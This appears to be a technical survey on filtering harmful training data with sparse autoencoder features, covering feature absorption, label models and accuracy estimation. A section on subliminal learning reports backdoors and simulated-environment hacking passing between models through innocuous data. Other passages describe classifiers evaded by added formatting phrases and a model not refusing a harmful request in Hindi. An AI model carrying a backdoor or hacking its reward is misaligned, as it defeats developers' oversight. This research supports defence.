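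For a Qwen model, the first SAE explained 57% of the variance in activations on chemistry and 46% on Russian, compared with 72% on general text. Adding the second SAE raised chemistry to 72% and Russian to 73%, and barely changed the figure for general text. Retraining the whole SAE on the debates worked better for the debates, but cut the variance it explained on general text to 52%. Adding 1,024 new features directly to the old SAE worked almost as well as training a separate one, so most of the benefit probably came from the domain text and the extra features.

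*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also proposes SAEs for particular subdomains, with a training objective that balances rare concepts against common ones. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether a concept needed to be common in the SAE's training data, in Claude's, or in both, because the two datasets were so similar. The gains from domain text suggest that rarity in the SAE's data causes at least part of the gap, and a developer can change that data without retraining the annotator.

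The gains in explained variance don't show whether the new features can identify harmful texts. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a preliminary study by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues of requests about biological weapons, provides some direct evidence. Training the SAE on extra biology text made classifiers built on its features more accurate on the synthetic test sets, but not on the human-written one. A developer also has to know which domain to target and find enough text about it, which is easy for biology in general, hard for one obscure weapon, and impossible for a danger nobody has thought of.

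### Information that never becomes a feature

Even a common concept can be missing from the features if the SAE leaves it in the reconstruction error. Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on this error alone, and it recognised harmful requests about as well as classifiers trained on the features or on the full activations. The features may have contained the same information as the error, because their SAE was trained with a penalty that makes feature strengths too small, which leaves traces of every feature in the error. But adding the error to the features closed the gap in cases where the features had done worse than the full activations.

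*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports a clearer gap in tests on Imagenette, a small set of labelled photographs. A linear classifier trained on the original representation reached an F1 score of about 0.998, while the best combinations of features reached 0.897 for one type of SAE and 0.752 for another. The classifier made more use of labels than the features did, and all the scores come from data used for fitting, so the exact size of the gap means little. The paper also warns that a low false-alarm rate on unfamiliar material doesn't show that a feature detects its concept reliably, since a feature can avoid false alarms by rarely firing.

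The annotator may not represent the concept. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a possible example. It trained SAEs on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and described 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence and terrorism. An English request connected with child sexual abuse activated features for words such as "child" and "sell", then features for sexual exploitation, and the model refused. A malicious request in Hindi activated the sexual exploitation features weakly or not at all, and the model didn't refuse. The paper concludes that the model doesn't understand these concepts in Hindi. The weak activations could also mean that the SAE is poor at Hindi, but the failure to refuse makes the paper's explanation more likely. The toxicity features in *Qwen-Scope* transferred badly to Amharic, possibly for a similar reason.

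In another case, the model had the knowledge but the known features didn't show it. Weng and colleagues asked the model about the purpose of 20 pornographic websites, 50 times each, and found three features that closely tracked its recognition of adult sites. These features hardly fired on onlyfans.com, although the model confidently classified the site as adult. The model may have used features that nobody had identified. A filter built on the three features would have missed text about one of the best-known sites in the category.

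A probe can help show why the features miss some material. If a probe trained on the annotator's activations recognises the missed material, the annotator represents it, and the developer should look for a better SAE or choice of features. If the probe fails despite having enough examples, the annotator probably doesn't represent the distinction in a simple form at that layer, so another SAE for the same layer is unlikely to help.

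### Features that the developer never selects

The developer may leave the right feature off the list even when the dictionary contains it. Whether this happens depends a lot on which SAE the developer searches. Weng and colleagues trained five SAEs, each with 20,480 features, on the output of one component in the middle of the model. They varied only the number of features that could be active at once, then counted the features they could connect to safety.

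| Active features allowed | Reconstruction error | Safety features found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The SAE with the most accurate reconstruction had no usable safety features. Developers who choose an SAE by its reconstruction error, a common measure of quality, could end up with one that is very poor at finding harmful text. Position in the model also mattered. An SAE trained at a different point in the same layer, with 200 active features allowed, yielded 505 safety features instead of 1,160. These counts don't show how much more harmful text the larger sets would catch.

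Describing every feature in every SAE would be expensive, so Weng and colleagues devised a cheaper test. A language model rewrote each of 10,000 harmful or sensitive texts to remove the relevant concept and change as little else as possible. They then counted the features that fired on the original but not on the rewritten version in more than a quarter of the pairs. This count ranked the five SAEs in the same order as the final number of safety features. A developer could use the test to compare SAEs before paying for any descriptions.

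The same pairs were used to select features within each SAE. Each feature had to meet a minimum precision (the share of its activations that fell on original texts) and a minimum recall (the share of original texts on which it fired). The recall minimum can discard the narrow features that would fill a gap. Suppose 2,500 texts concern violence and 25 of them describe one unusual method of attack. A feature that fires only on those 25 has perfect precision but 1% recall, so a 5% minimum would exclude it. Measuring recall within smaller categories reduces this problem if someone has listed the right categories.

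Developers can also miss harmful material by discarding features that are poorly described. Weng and colleagues had three language models describe the same features, then tested how well each description predicted where its feature would fire. Descriptions by DeepSeek-R1 passed the researchers' threshold for 80% of the features, compared with 72% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 43% for QwQ-32B. A developer who discarded every feature that failed would have kept nearly twice as many with DeepSeek-R1 as with QwQ-32B. Rathi and Radford set a strict minimum score for descriptions in their medical experiment, which may have excluded some medical features because their descriptions were poor. Even a well-described feature can fail to fire on some relevant texts because a more specific feature fires instead, which is called feature absorption.

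Selecting more features from the same dictionary helps only if the dictionary contains a feature that fires on the missing material. In the forum example, the rule missed 200 harmful documents, 150 of them about the nerve agent. More features might catch the other 50 and raise recall from 80% to 85%. If no feature responds to the nerve agent, recall can't rise further, but each added feature can still bring more false flags. The Qwen team's 99.74% feature coverage has a similar limit, since it doesn't account for dangers missing from the list of target features.

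### Adding other annotators and text classifiers

A second annotator model can help if it represents things that the first one doesn't. For instance, a model trained on more Hindi might recognise the request that Qwen missed. Using a different type of SAE on the same model may also help. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that each type of SAE is biased towards concepts arranged in a particular way, so different types recover different concepts. However, annotators and SAEs trained on similar web text are likely to miss many of the same rare subjects.

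Ordinary text classifiers and probes can cover the subjects that the developer already knows to be dangerous, so features can be reserved for discovering unknown dangerous subjects, as *Position* (2025) also recommends. Suppose the developer removes every text that either a feature filter or a text classifier flags. If each catches 80% of harmful texts and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 96%, but if they miss the same texts, the total stays at 80%. The developer also loses every harmless text that either one flags by mistake.

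Bricken and colleagues found that two different classifiers can miss the same harmful prompts. In their synthetic training data, requests with academic formatting instructions were usually harmless, so their feature classifier learned to treat a feature for such instructions as evidence of harmlessness. When they added phrases like a request for a 150-word abstract to 300 harmful prompts, both this classifier and one trained on raw activations labeled almost all of them harmless. Both had learned from the same flawed examples, so a useful second classifier should have different training data as well as a different method.

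### Data that teaches more than it contains

Some data can change a model without containing any sign of the change. In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's output picks up a trait that the output never mentions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model, for example, that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers sometimes expressed a preference for cats too. The effect was reliable in several OpenAI models and also appeared in an open Qwen model.

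Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that began training from different random parameters. They explained this with a theoretical result that, under certain conditions, training a student on a teacher's outputs moves it towards the teacher if both started from the same parameters. Later evidence shows that a shared starting point makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the number experiment with small Pythia and OLMo models under many training settings. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any control student. When the models differed in both starting parameters and the order of their training data, 19% did, and the median increase among those students was 0.8 percentage points,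 compared with 35.3 for the same model.

Another study of larger models, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), found that three animal preferences did not transfer between an OLMo and a Qwen model in either direction. The risk is therefore probably much smaller for a developer whose synthetic data comes from an unrelated model than for a company that uses one of its own models to write training data for a closely related model.

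Tang and colleagues' results also suggest why feature labels would work poorly on such data. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that preserved only the overall frequency of each number, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. If much of the trait is in how often certain numbers occur across thousands of examples, no single example is harmful, and labelling one text at a time would not detect the trait.

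The effect extends beyond numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher with a preference for dolphins paraphrased unrelated text, and training on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points. The increase was 18 points when the text contradicted the preference, even after strict checks that the paraphrases were faithful. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in eight more fine-tuning tasks, though in summarisation a preference for whales transferred almost completely and one for giraffes didn't transfer at all. Most of this work concerns harmless preferences, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor and a tendency to hack in a simulated environment also transferred, and cautions that the effect depends heavily on the setup.

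A model can also produce harmful content by combining things it learned from harmless examples. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) studied this in image generation. The researchers trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on about eight million images, varying the share that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe. They tested each model on 10,000 prompts, 90% of them designed to produce unsafe images. With the original share of flagged images (1.2%), 20.6% of outputs were unsafe. Removing all the flagged images lowered this only to 16.6%.

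To test whether unsafe images that the classifier missed explained the result, Friedrich and colleagues kept only images that four different classifiers all called safe. This removed another 14.7% of the data, but 13.6% of outputs were still unsafe. Using real photographs instead of synthetic images raised the share to 23.1%, so artificial training images don't explain the result either. On ordinary prompts, about 1% of outputs were unsafe with or without filtering.

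Friedrich and colleagues think the model builds unsafe scenes out of safe parts. A model that has learned to draw people, knives and red liquid separately could plausibly draw an attack. But the four classifiers could still share blind spots, and the model also used a text encoder trained elsewhere. Switching to an encoder trained to avoid unsafe meanings cut unsafe outputs to 9.6%, so the encoder explains only part of the result. The experiment used image classifiers instead of features, but even a perfect feature filter would leave the safe parts in place.

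The advantage of filtering also shrank in later training. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered model on a small set of attractive photographs that all four classifiers labelled safe, and the share of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suggest the model became better at producing realistic images of every kind.

Better labels can't fix these problems, because the individual examples are harmless. For text written by a model, *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model wrote it and testing that model for unwanted traits. This requires reliable records and a test for the right trait, and it doesn't help with skills that a successor assembles from ordinary human-written text. A developer can look for those only by testing the successor.

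## What happens when one concept is split across many features?

A labelling rule that relies on one feature starts to miss cases when the concept is split across several. Larger dictionaries tend to divide a concept among narrower features, and a general feature can stop firing on cases where a narrower one fires instead. Combining several features recovers many of the missed cases, but the best combination for one dictionary can fail badly on another.

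### How features split

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues first described feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained SAEs of different sizes on a one-layer language model. The SAE with 512 features had one that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 features had three base64 features, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one fired mainly on letters, another on digits, and the third on strings that encode ordinary text. Together they seemed to cover the same base64 text as the original feature, but a developer who picked only one would have missed much of it.

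Splitting happens because SAE training favours using few active features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can represent them with six features, two of which fire on a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so only one fires on a blue square. The larger dictionary reconstructs the same activations with half as many active features, but it has no feature for "blue".

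### How a specific feature absorbs a general one

Splitting does little harm if the developer finds all the parts. Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general feature still exists and its description looks right.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using spelling, where the correct labels are certain. They had Gemma 2 2B name the first letter of words and looked for the feature that best matched each letter. In one SAE, the feature for words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word. A feature for the word "short" fired instead.

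Setting the "short" feature to zero reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than zeroing any other feature did. This effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the part of the feature that pointed in a linear probe's "starts with S" direction. So for this word, the "short" feature carried the first-letter information that the general "starts with S" feature normally carries.

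Chanin and colleagues also proved that a sparsity penalty encourages absorption when a specific concept always occurs together with a general one. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. When both concepts are present, the specific feature has a strength of 1 and the general feature has a strength of $1-\delta$. The specific feature's direction supplies the missing part, so the reconstruction is perfect for any $\delta$. The average total strength is

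$$S(\delta) = p_{\text{both}}\,(2-\delta) + p_{\text{general}}$$

Here $p_{\text{both}}$ is the share of tokens with both concepts and $p_{\text{general}}$ is the share with only the general one. If these are 5% and 20%, full absorption lowers the average from 0.30 to 0.25 without worsening the reconstruction. Training similarly favors absorption in SAEs with a hard limit on active features, because absorption leaves room for another feature to fire.

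Harmful subjects rarely fit a strict hierarchy, in which the specific concept never occurs without the general one. In one simulation, the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The general feature still fired when both were present, but at a strength of 0.67 instead of 1. A labeling rule that requires a minimum strength could therefore miss the general concept in those examples.

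*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for a different effect, in which narrow features merge into a general one. If $k$ related concepts are active at once, separate features incur a sparsity penalty of $\lambda k$. One shared feature reduces the penalty to $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$, where $\alpha$ is the size of each concept's distinctive part. The shared feature has a lower total of penalty and error when $\lambda > \alpha^2 k/(k-1)$. A very sparse SAE might therefore have a feature for poisons but none for cyanide or arsenic.

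### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. No SAE's letter features matched the linear probes. Their absorption rate is the share of words that the probe classifies correctly but for which none of the letter's own features activate and one other feature clearly supplies the letter. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs.

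*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports an absorption rate of 0.49 on the same test for a common type of SAE that averages 40 active features per token. This probably understates the problem, because the test doesn't count cases where several features share the absorption or the letter feature fires weakly. But spelling may be unusually prone to absorption, since every word that starts with S could have its own feature. Nobody has published a comparable rate for harmful subjects.

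Sparsity also affects the kind of mistakes features make. In the spelling tests, SAEs with few active features tended to have letter features with high precision and low recall, and SAEs with many active features tended to have the reverse. A developer who mainly wants to avoid missing harmful text should therefore consider a less sparse SAE.

### Four rules for one concept

In an invented example, a developer wants to remove documents about poisoning people and has a test set of 1,000 documents, 100 of them on this subject. The developer selects a general "poison" feature and three narrow ones for cyanide, arsenic and toxic mushrooms. The cyanide feature has absorbed the cyanide cases, so the general feature doesn't activate on them.

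| Features that fire | Documents about poisoning people | Other documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison only | 25 | 10 |
| Cyanide only | 25 | 3 |
| Arsenic only | 0 | 8 |
| Mushrooms only | 0 | 12 |
| Poison and arsenic | 25 | 0 |
| Poison and mushrooms | 20 | 5 |
| None | 5 | 862 |

The poison feature alone finds 70 of the 100 documents and misses every one about cyanide. If any of the four features is enough to flag a document, the filter finds 95, but it also removes recipes and geology reports. Requiring two features to fire, as Rathi and Radford did for medical tokens, gives the best precision but misses more than half of the target documents.

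A weighted sum does better. The developer gives the poison and cyanide features a weight of 2 and the other two a weight of 1, then flags any document that scores at least 2. Either the poison or the cyanide feature is enough by itself, while the arsenic and mushroom features must fire together. This finds 95 documents and wrongly flags only 18.

Now suppose the developer switches to a wider dictionary, finds four features with the same descriptions, and keeps the rules unchanged. The arsenic and mushroom features absorb their cases too. New features for other poisons, which aren't on the developer's list, absorb another 15 cases. The general feature fires on only 10 of the 100 documents.

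| Rule | Recall, first dictionary | Precision, first dictionary | Recall, wider dictionary | Precision, wider dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison feature alone | 70% | 82% | 10% | 50% |
| Any feature | 95% | 71% | 80% | 68% |
| At least two features | 45% | 90% | 0% | Nothing flagged |
| Weighted sum | 95% | 84% | 35% | 73% |

The rule that worked best on the first dictionary now misses almost two thirds of the target documents. Raising the two lower weights to 2 would bring recall back to 80%, but the weighted sum would then be the same as the any-feature rule. The developer would have to add the new features to the list to find the other 15 documents. Without labelled examples, the developer might not notice that the rule was missing documents.

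Real dictionaries can change in this way. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on a small model that writes children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on female words, including the names Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the matching feature no longer fired on "Lily", because a feature for that name had absorbed it.

### No single list of features

Some features in a wider dictionary hold information that a smaller one lacks, while others overlap with features the smaller one already has. Leask and colleagues found both kinds when they moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones for the same model. The first kind improved the reconstruction, and the second made it worse. Bussmann and colleagues report that when the dictionary doubled in size, only about a third of the features in the larger SAE were new.

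Leask and colleagues also trained an SAE on another SAE's feature directions. This split a feature for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that no dictionary size is correct for every purpose, and suggest trying several to see which suits the task.

SAEs of the same size can also learn different features, because training starts from random numbers. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets those numbers. In an SAE with about 131,000 features for part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features also appeared under other seeds.

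Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs. The two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and ways of matching features, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

The features that rarely reappeared were less active and contributed little to the reconstruction. Many responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. A broad harmful subject is therefore fairly likely to have a stable feature, but a rare subject may not. A feature that matters little for reconstruction could also still matter for safety. But the unstable features covered similar regions of activation space in each SAE, so learning new weights over many features might recover a concept even if no single feature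 matches the old one.

More training data makes features more reproducible but doesn't reliably reduce absorption. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Even with these smaller amounts, reconstruction was close to that of the full-data SAE, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that two SAEs have the same features.

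### Grouping related features

A developer can group related features and count the group as firing when any member fires. Each concept then gets a single vote, which avoids some of the overlap that can distort accuracy estimates made without true labels.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues linked features that tended to be active on the same tokens, with a similarity of at least about 0.4. Leask and colleagues linked features whose directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in GPT-2 or 0.4 in Gemma. Both teams linked features to compare dictionaries, and neither reports how well groups of linked features classify text.

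Absorption makes grouping harder. A general feature and the feature that absorbed it rarely fire together, so grouping by shared activity won't link them within one dictionary. Grouping by similar directions can miss the link too. The real "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, so a cut-off of 0.4 would probably have left it out. It fired about five times as strongly as the general feature, which made up for the low similarity. In theory the similarity should be higher, because the absorbing feature includes the general direction, and full absorption gives 0.71 in Chanin and colleagues' simplest model.

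Comparing a smaller SAE with a larger one might avoid this problem. If the smaller SAE has a general feature without gaps, the developer can run both SAEs over the same text and see which of the larger one's features fire in the same places as the general feature. In the children's stories, the smaller SAE's feature for female words would have led the developer to the larger SAE's feature for "Lily".

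### Changing how SAEs are trained

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, address absorption during training. Bussmann and colleagues divided a dictionary of 65,536 features into five nested ones, the smallest containing the first 2,048 features. Each has to rebuild the activation without the features outside it:

$$L = \sum_{m} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m \rVert^2$$

The vector $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the activation rebuilt from the first $m$ features. If an early feature for female names stopped firing on "Lily", the smallest dictionary would rebuild the activation on that token badly, even if a later feature covered it. The loss therefore discourages later features from absorbing earlier ones.

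With 40 active features on average, this lowered the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05. Each letter needed one feature on average instead of three. Across 35 classification tasks, the best single feature also classified text more accurately than the standard SAE's best single feature. The reconstruction explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

These are the strongest results among the remedies, but *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that, even with nesting, different training runs may produce different features.

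In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) trained Matryoshka SAEs on text with 30% of the tokens replaced by dots, to break up words that usually occur together. With 20 active features, the score on a 100-point scale where higher means less absorption rose from 86.1 to 88.5 for Pythia and from 90.8 to 94.6 for Gemma. With 80 or 160 active features, Gemma's score fell slightly. Classifiers built on the features improved by 1.5 to 2.4 points on unfamiliar text, but probes on the original activations still did better.

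Other changes aim to make features more stable or to reduce the number of dead features, which never fire. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) required the inner product of each feature's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1. This made features more consistent across seeds and cut dead features from about 20% to nearly zero in a small dictionary. However, the requirement doesn't rule out absorption, because the absorbing features in Chanin and colleagues' proof meet it at every value of $\delta$.

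*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) also reduces dead features, using a different penalty. The paper focuses on reconstruction and feature use, so its results don't show whether the change produces better labels.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE. A feature list based on it should be easier to reproduce, but the method requires several training runs and may discard features for rare subjects.

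### Using a probe instead

A probe avoids the problem of choosing the right features. It needs labelled examples, but so does tuning a rule over several features. The developer also has to retune that rule whenever the SAE changes, whereas a probe for the same model and layer is unaffected.

A probe can have gaps too. If its training examples cover arsenic and mushrooms but not cyanide, it may miss cyanide. The narrow features that complicate a voting rule can help identify which kinds of poisoning the examples should include.

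## How can accuracy be estimated without true labels?

A developer can estimate the accuracy of several labelling functions from how often they agree with each other. This works if their errors are independent and most of them do better than chance. In principle, these estimates could replace the labelled test set that a developer would otherwise need to choose weights for several features. The estimates are much less reliable for rare harms, because nearly all the text that the functions vote on is harmless.

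### From patient records to labelling functions

Estimating accuracy without true labels goes back at least to medical statistics. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often individual observers made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the true answers. They used expectation maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the error rates.

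A simple version starts by treating the majority answer for each patient as true and counting how often each observer disagrees with it. It then recalculates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to observers with lower error rates. It uses these probabilities to update the error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, point out that EM is only guaranteed to reach a local maximum, a solution that is better than similar solutions but may not be the best overall.

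Data programming applies this idea to labelling functions, which can abstain. A developer runs every function over the unlabelled text and records the votes in a table, with 1 for "harmful", −1 for "harmless" and 0 for an abstention. The forum example from earlier would start like this:

| Text | Chemical feature | Intent feature | Warning feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to use the cleaners' fumes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
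| Advice never to mix the cleaners | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cake recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ratner and colleagues treat the table as the product of a random process. Each text has an unknown true label $Y$. Function $i$ votes with probability $\beta_i$, and when it votes, it is right with probability $\alpha_i$. If the $m$ functions make independent errors and the two classes are equally common, the probability of a row of votes $\Lambda$ together with the label $Y$ is

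$$P(\Lambda, Y) = \frac{1}{2}\prod_{i=1}^{m} \begin{cases} \beta_i\,\alpha_i & \text{if } \Lambda_i = Y \\ \beta_i\,(1-\alpha_i) & \text{if } \Lambda_i = -Y \\ 1-\beta_i & \text{if } \Lambda_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

The developer doesn't know $Y$, so they fit the model by adding up each row's probability under both possible labels, then choosing the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the whole table most probable.

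Ratner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, adding unlabelled data reduces the errors at the same rate as adding labelled data reduces a supervised method's errors. Their proof covers functions that vote on 30% to 50% of examples and are right 80% to 90% of the time, which they say is typical of hand-written rules. An SAE feature for a dangerous subject would vote far less often.

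### Why three functions are enough

With three functions, the accuracies follow from simple arithmetic. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, built a label model called FlyingSquid on this result. Suppose that three functions vote on every text, and write each vote $v_i$ and the true label $y$ as 1 or −1. The product $v_i y$ is 1 when the function is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is

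$$a_i = E[v_i y] = 2 \times \text{accuracy}_i - 1$$

A coin toss has $a = 0$ and a perfect function has $a = 1$. Nobody can observe $a_i$ without the true labels, but anyone can observe $v_1 v_2$, which is 1 when functions 1 and 2 agree and −1 when they disagree. Because $y^2$ is always 1, $v_1 v_2$ equals $(v_1 y)(v_2 y)$. If the functions make independent errors, and each one errs equally often in both classes, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

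$$E[v_1 v_2] = a_1 a_2, \qquad E[v_1 v_3] = a_1 a_3, \qquad E[v_2 v_3] = a_2 a_3$$

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only $a_1$:

$$a_1^2 = \frac{E[v_1 v_2]\; E[v_1 v_3]}{E[v_2 v_3]}$$

Suppose functions 1, 2 and 3 have true accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The developer doesn't know these accuracies, but finds that functions 1 and 2 agree on 74% of texts, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives averages of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then $a_1^2 = 0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$, so $a_1 = 0.8$ and the accuracy of function 1 is 0.9. The same calculation gives accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 for functions 2 and 3.

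The square root could also be −0.8. Functions with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would agree exactly as often, since each would give the opposite vote. Agreement can't distinguish three good functions from three that are usually wrong, so the developer has to assume that most of the functions do better than chance. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *Learning Hyper Label Model for Programmatic Weak Supervision* that every label model makes some assumption of this kind, because any table of votes is compatible with any set of true labels.

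Weak functions also make the estimates unstable. If function 3 were right only 55% of the time, $E[v_2 v_3]$ would be 0.06. In a sample of 1,000 texts, sampling error could easily halve that figure, and the estimated accuracy of function 1 would then be 107%. The error bound that Fu and colleagues prove grows very quickly as the weakest function approaches chance. With more than three functions, Fu and colleagues calculate each accuracy from every possible trio and take the mean or median. Using a single random trio instead lowered performance by 23.8 points on average in their tests.

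### From accuracies to a label

Once the developer has the accuracies, each vote gets a weight equal to the logarithm of its odds of being right. *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025) shows that, for independent functions, finding the probability of a label amounts to a weighted vote. In the symmetric case above, with a share $p$ of texts harmful,

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{votes})}{P(\text{harmless} \mid \text{votes})} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \sum_i v_i \ln\frac{\text{accuracy}_i}{1-\text{accuracy}_i}$$

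An abstention counts as zero. The weights for accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. If half of the texts are harmful, some possible votes give these probabilities:

| Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Probability that the text is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | 98.8% |
| Harmful | Harmful | Harmless | 93.9% |
| Harmful | Harmless | Harmful | 84.0% |
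| Harmful | Harmless | Abstains | 69.2% |
| Harmful | Harmless | Harmless | 49.1% |

When all three functions vote, the more probable label is always the majority label. The weights only break ties and determine how certain each label is. They would change more labels if the accuracies were further apart. For example, a function with 95% accuracy would outvote two with 70%.

In *Snorkel*, Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2019) also used the probabilities to train a final classifier. With this method, a text with an 84% probability of being harmful counts as 84% harmful and 16% harmless in the training loss. The classifier takes the text itself as input, so it can learn signs of the class that none of the labelling functions use. In one medical task, all 33 functions abstained on a sentence about weakness after a dose of magnesium, but the classifier correctly labelled it as describing a side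 effect. A classifier trained on feature labels might fill some of the features' coverage gaps if the missed text resembles text that the features do flag.

### When harmful text is rare

Most features can only vote "harmful" or abstain. If every chosen feature works this way, any two that vote on the same text will agree, and the model in the vote-table example would estimate their error rate as zero. The model also assumes that a function abstains equally often in both classes, whereas a useful harm feature abstains much more often on harmless text. The developer should therefore count abstentions as evidence by recording each vote as 1 if the feature fires and 0 if it doesn't.

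Accuracy is also a poor measure here. With a prevalence of 0.1%, a function that never fired would be 99.9% accurate. Jaffe and colleagues instead estimate sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and specificity, the share of harmless texts that a function leaves unflagged. These combine into

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

This is how much more often a feature fires on harmful texts than on harmless ones. The Qwen team calculated the same quantity, $\Delta_f$, from labelled examples when they chose toxicity features.

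If two features are independent within each class, they can only be correlated overall because both fire more often on harmful texts. Moving from a harmless text to a harmful one raises their chances of firing by $J_1$ and $J_2$. The variance of a label that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise is $p(1-p)$, so

$$\text{Cov}(v_1, v_2) = p(1-p)\,J_1 J_2$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when half of the texts are harmful and about 0.001 when one in a thousand is, so the signal is about 250 times weaker in the second case. The table shows the effect on a million documents. The strong features each flag 80% of harmful documents and 1% of harmless ones, while the weak features each flag 50% of harmful documents and 5% of harmless ones. The expected column shows how many documents both features would flag if they flagged documents independently.

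| Pair of features | Prevalence | Expected shared flags | Actual shared flags | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | 164,025 | 320,050 | 156,025 |
| Strong | 0.1% | 116 | 740 | 623 |
| Weak | 50% | 75,625 | 126,250 | 50,625 |
| Weak | 0.1% | 2,545 | 2,747 | 202 |

The excess is the only evidence of accuracy that the pair provides. Three features give three covariances, and the same division as before gives

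$$J_1 = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Cov}(v_1,v_2)\;\text{Cov}(v_1,v_3)}{p(1-p)\;\text{Cov}(v_2,v_3)}}$$

If $q_1$ is the share of all documents on which feature 1 fires, the feature's sensitivity is $q_1 + (1-p)J_1$ and its specificity is $1 - q_1 + pJ_1$. With a million documents and a known prevalence, the standard error of the sensitivity estimates would be about 2 percentage points for three strong features and about 9 points for three weak ones.

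The estimate can therefore still work at a prevalence of 0.1%, but it needs a lot of text and very nearly independent errors. The weak pair's shared flags include about 2,500 harmless documents. If the two features falsely flagged the same documents 8% more often than chance, the excess would double.

The estimate also requires the right prevalence. If the developer assumes 0.2% when the true prevalence is 0.1%, the estimated $J$ for the same strong feature falls from 0.79 to 0.56, so its estimated recall falls from 80% to 57%. Its estimated precision rises from 7% to 11%.

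Jaffe and colleagues found two ways to estimate the prevalence from the votes. One uses the average product of three functions' deviations from their means. If the functions are independent in threes as well as in pairs, this is

$$E[(v_1-q_1)(v_2-q_2)(v_3-q_3)] = p(1-p)(1-2p)\,J_1 J_2 J_3$$

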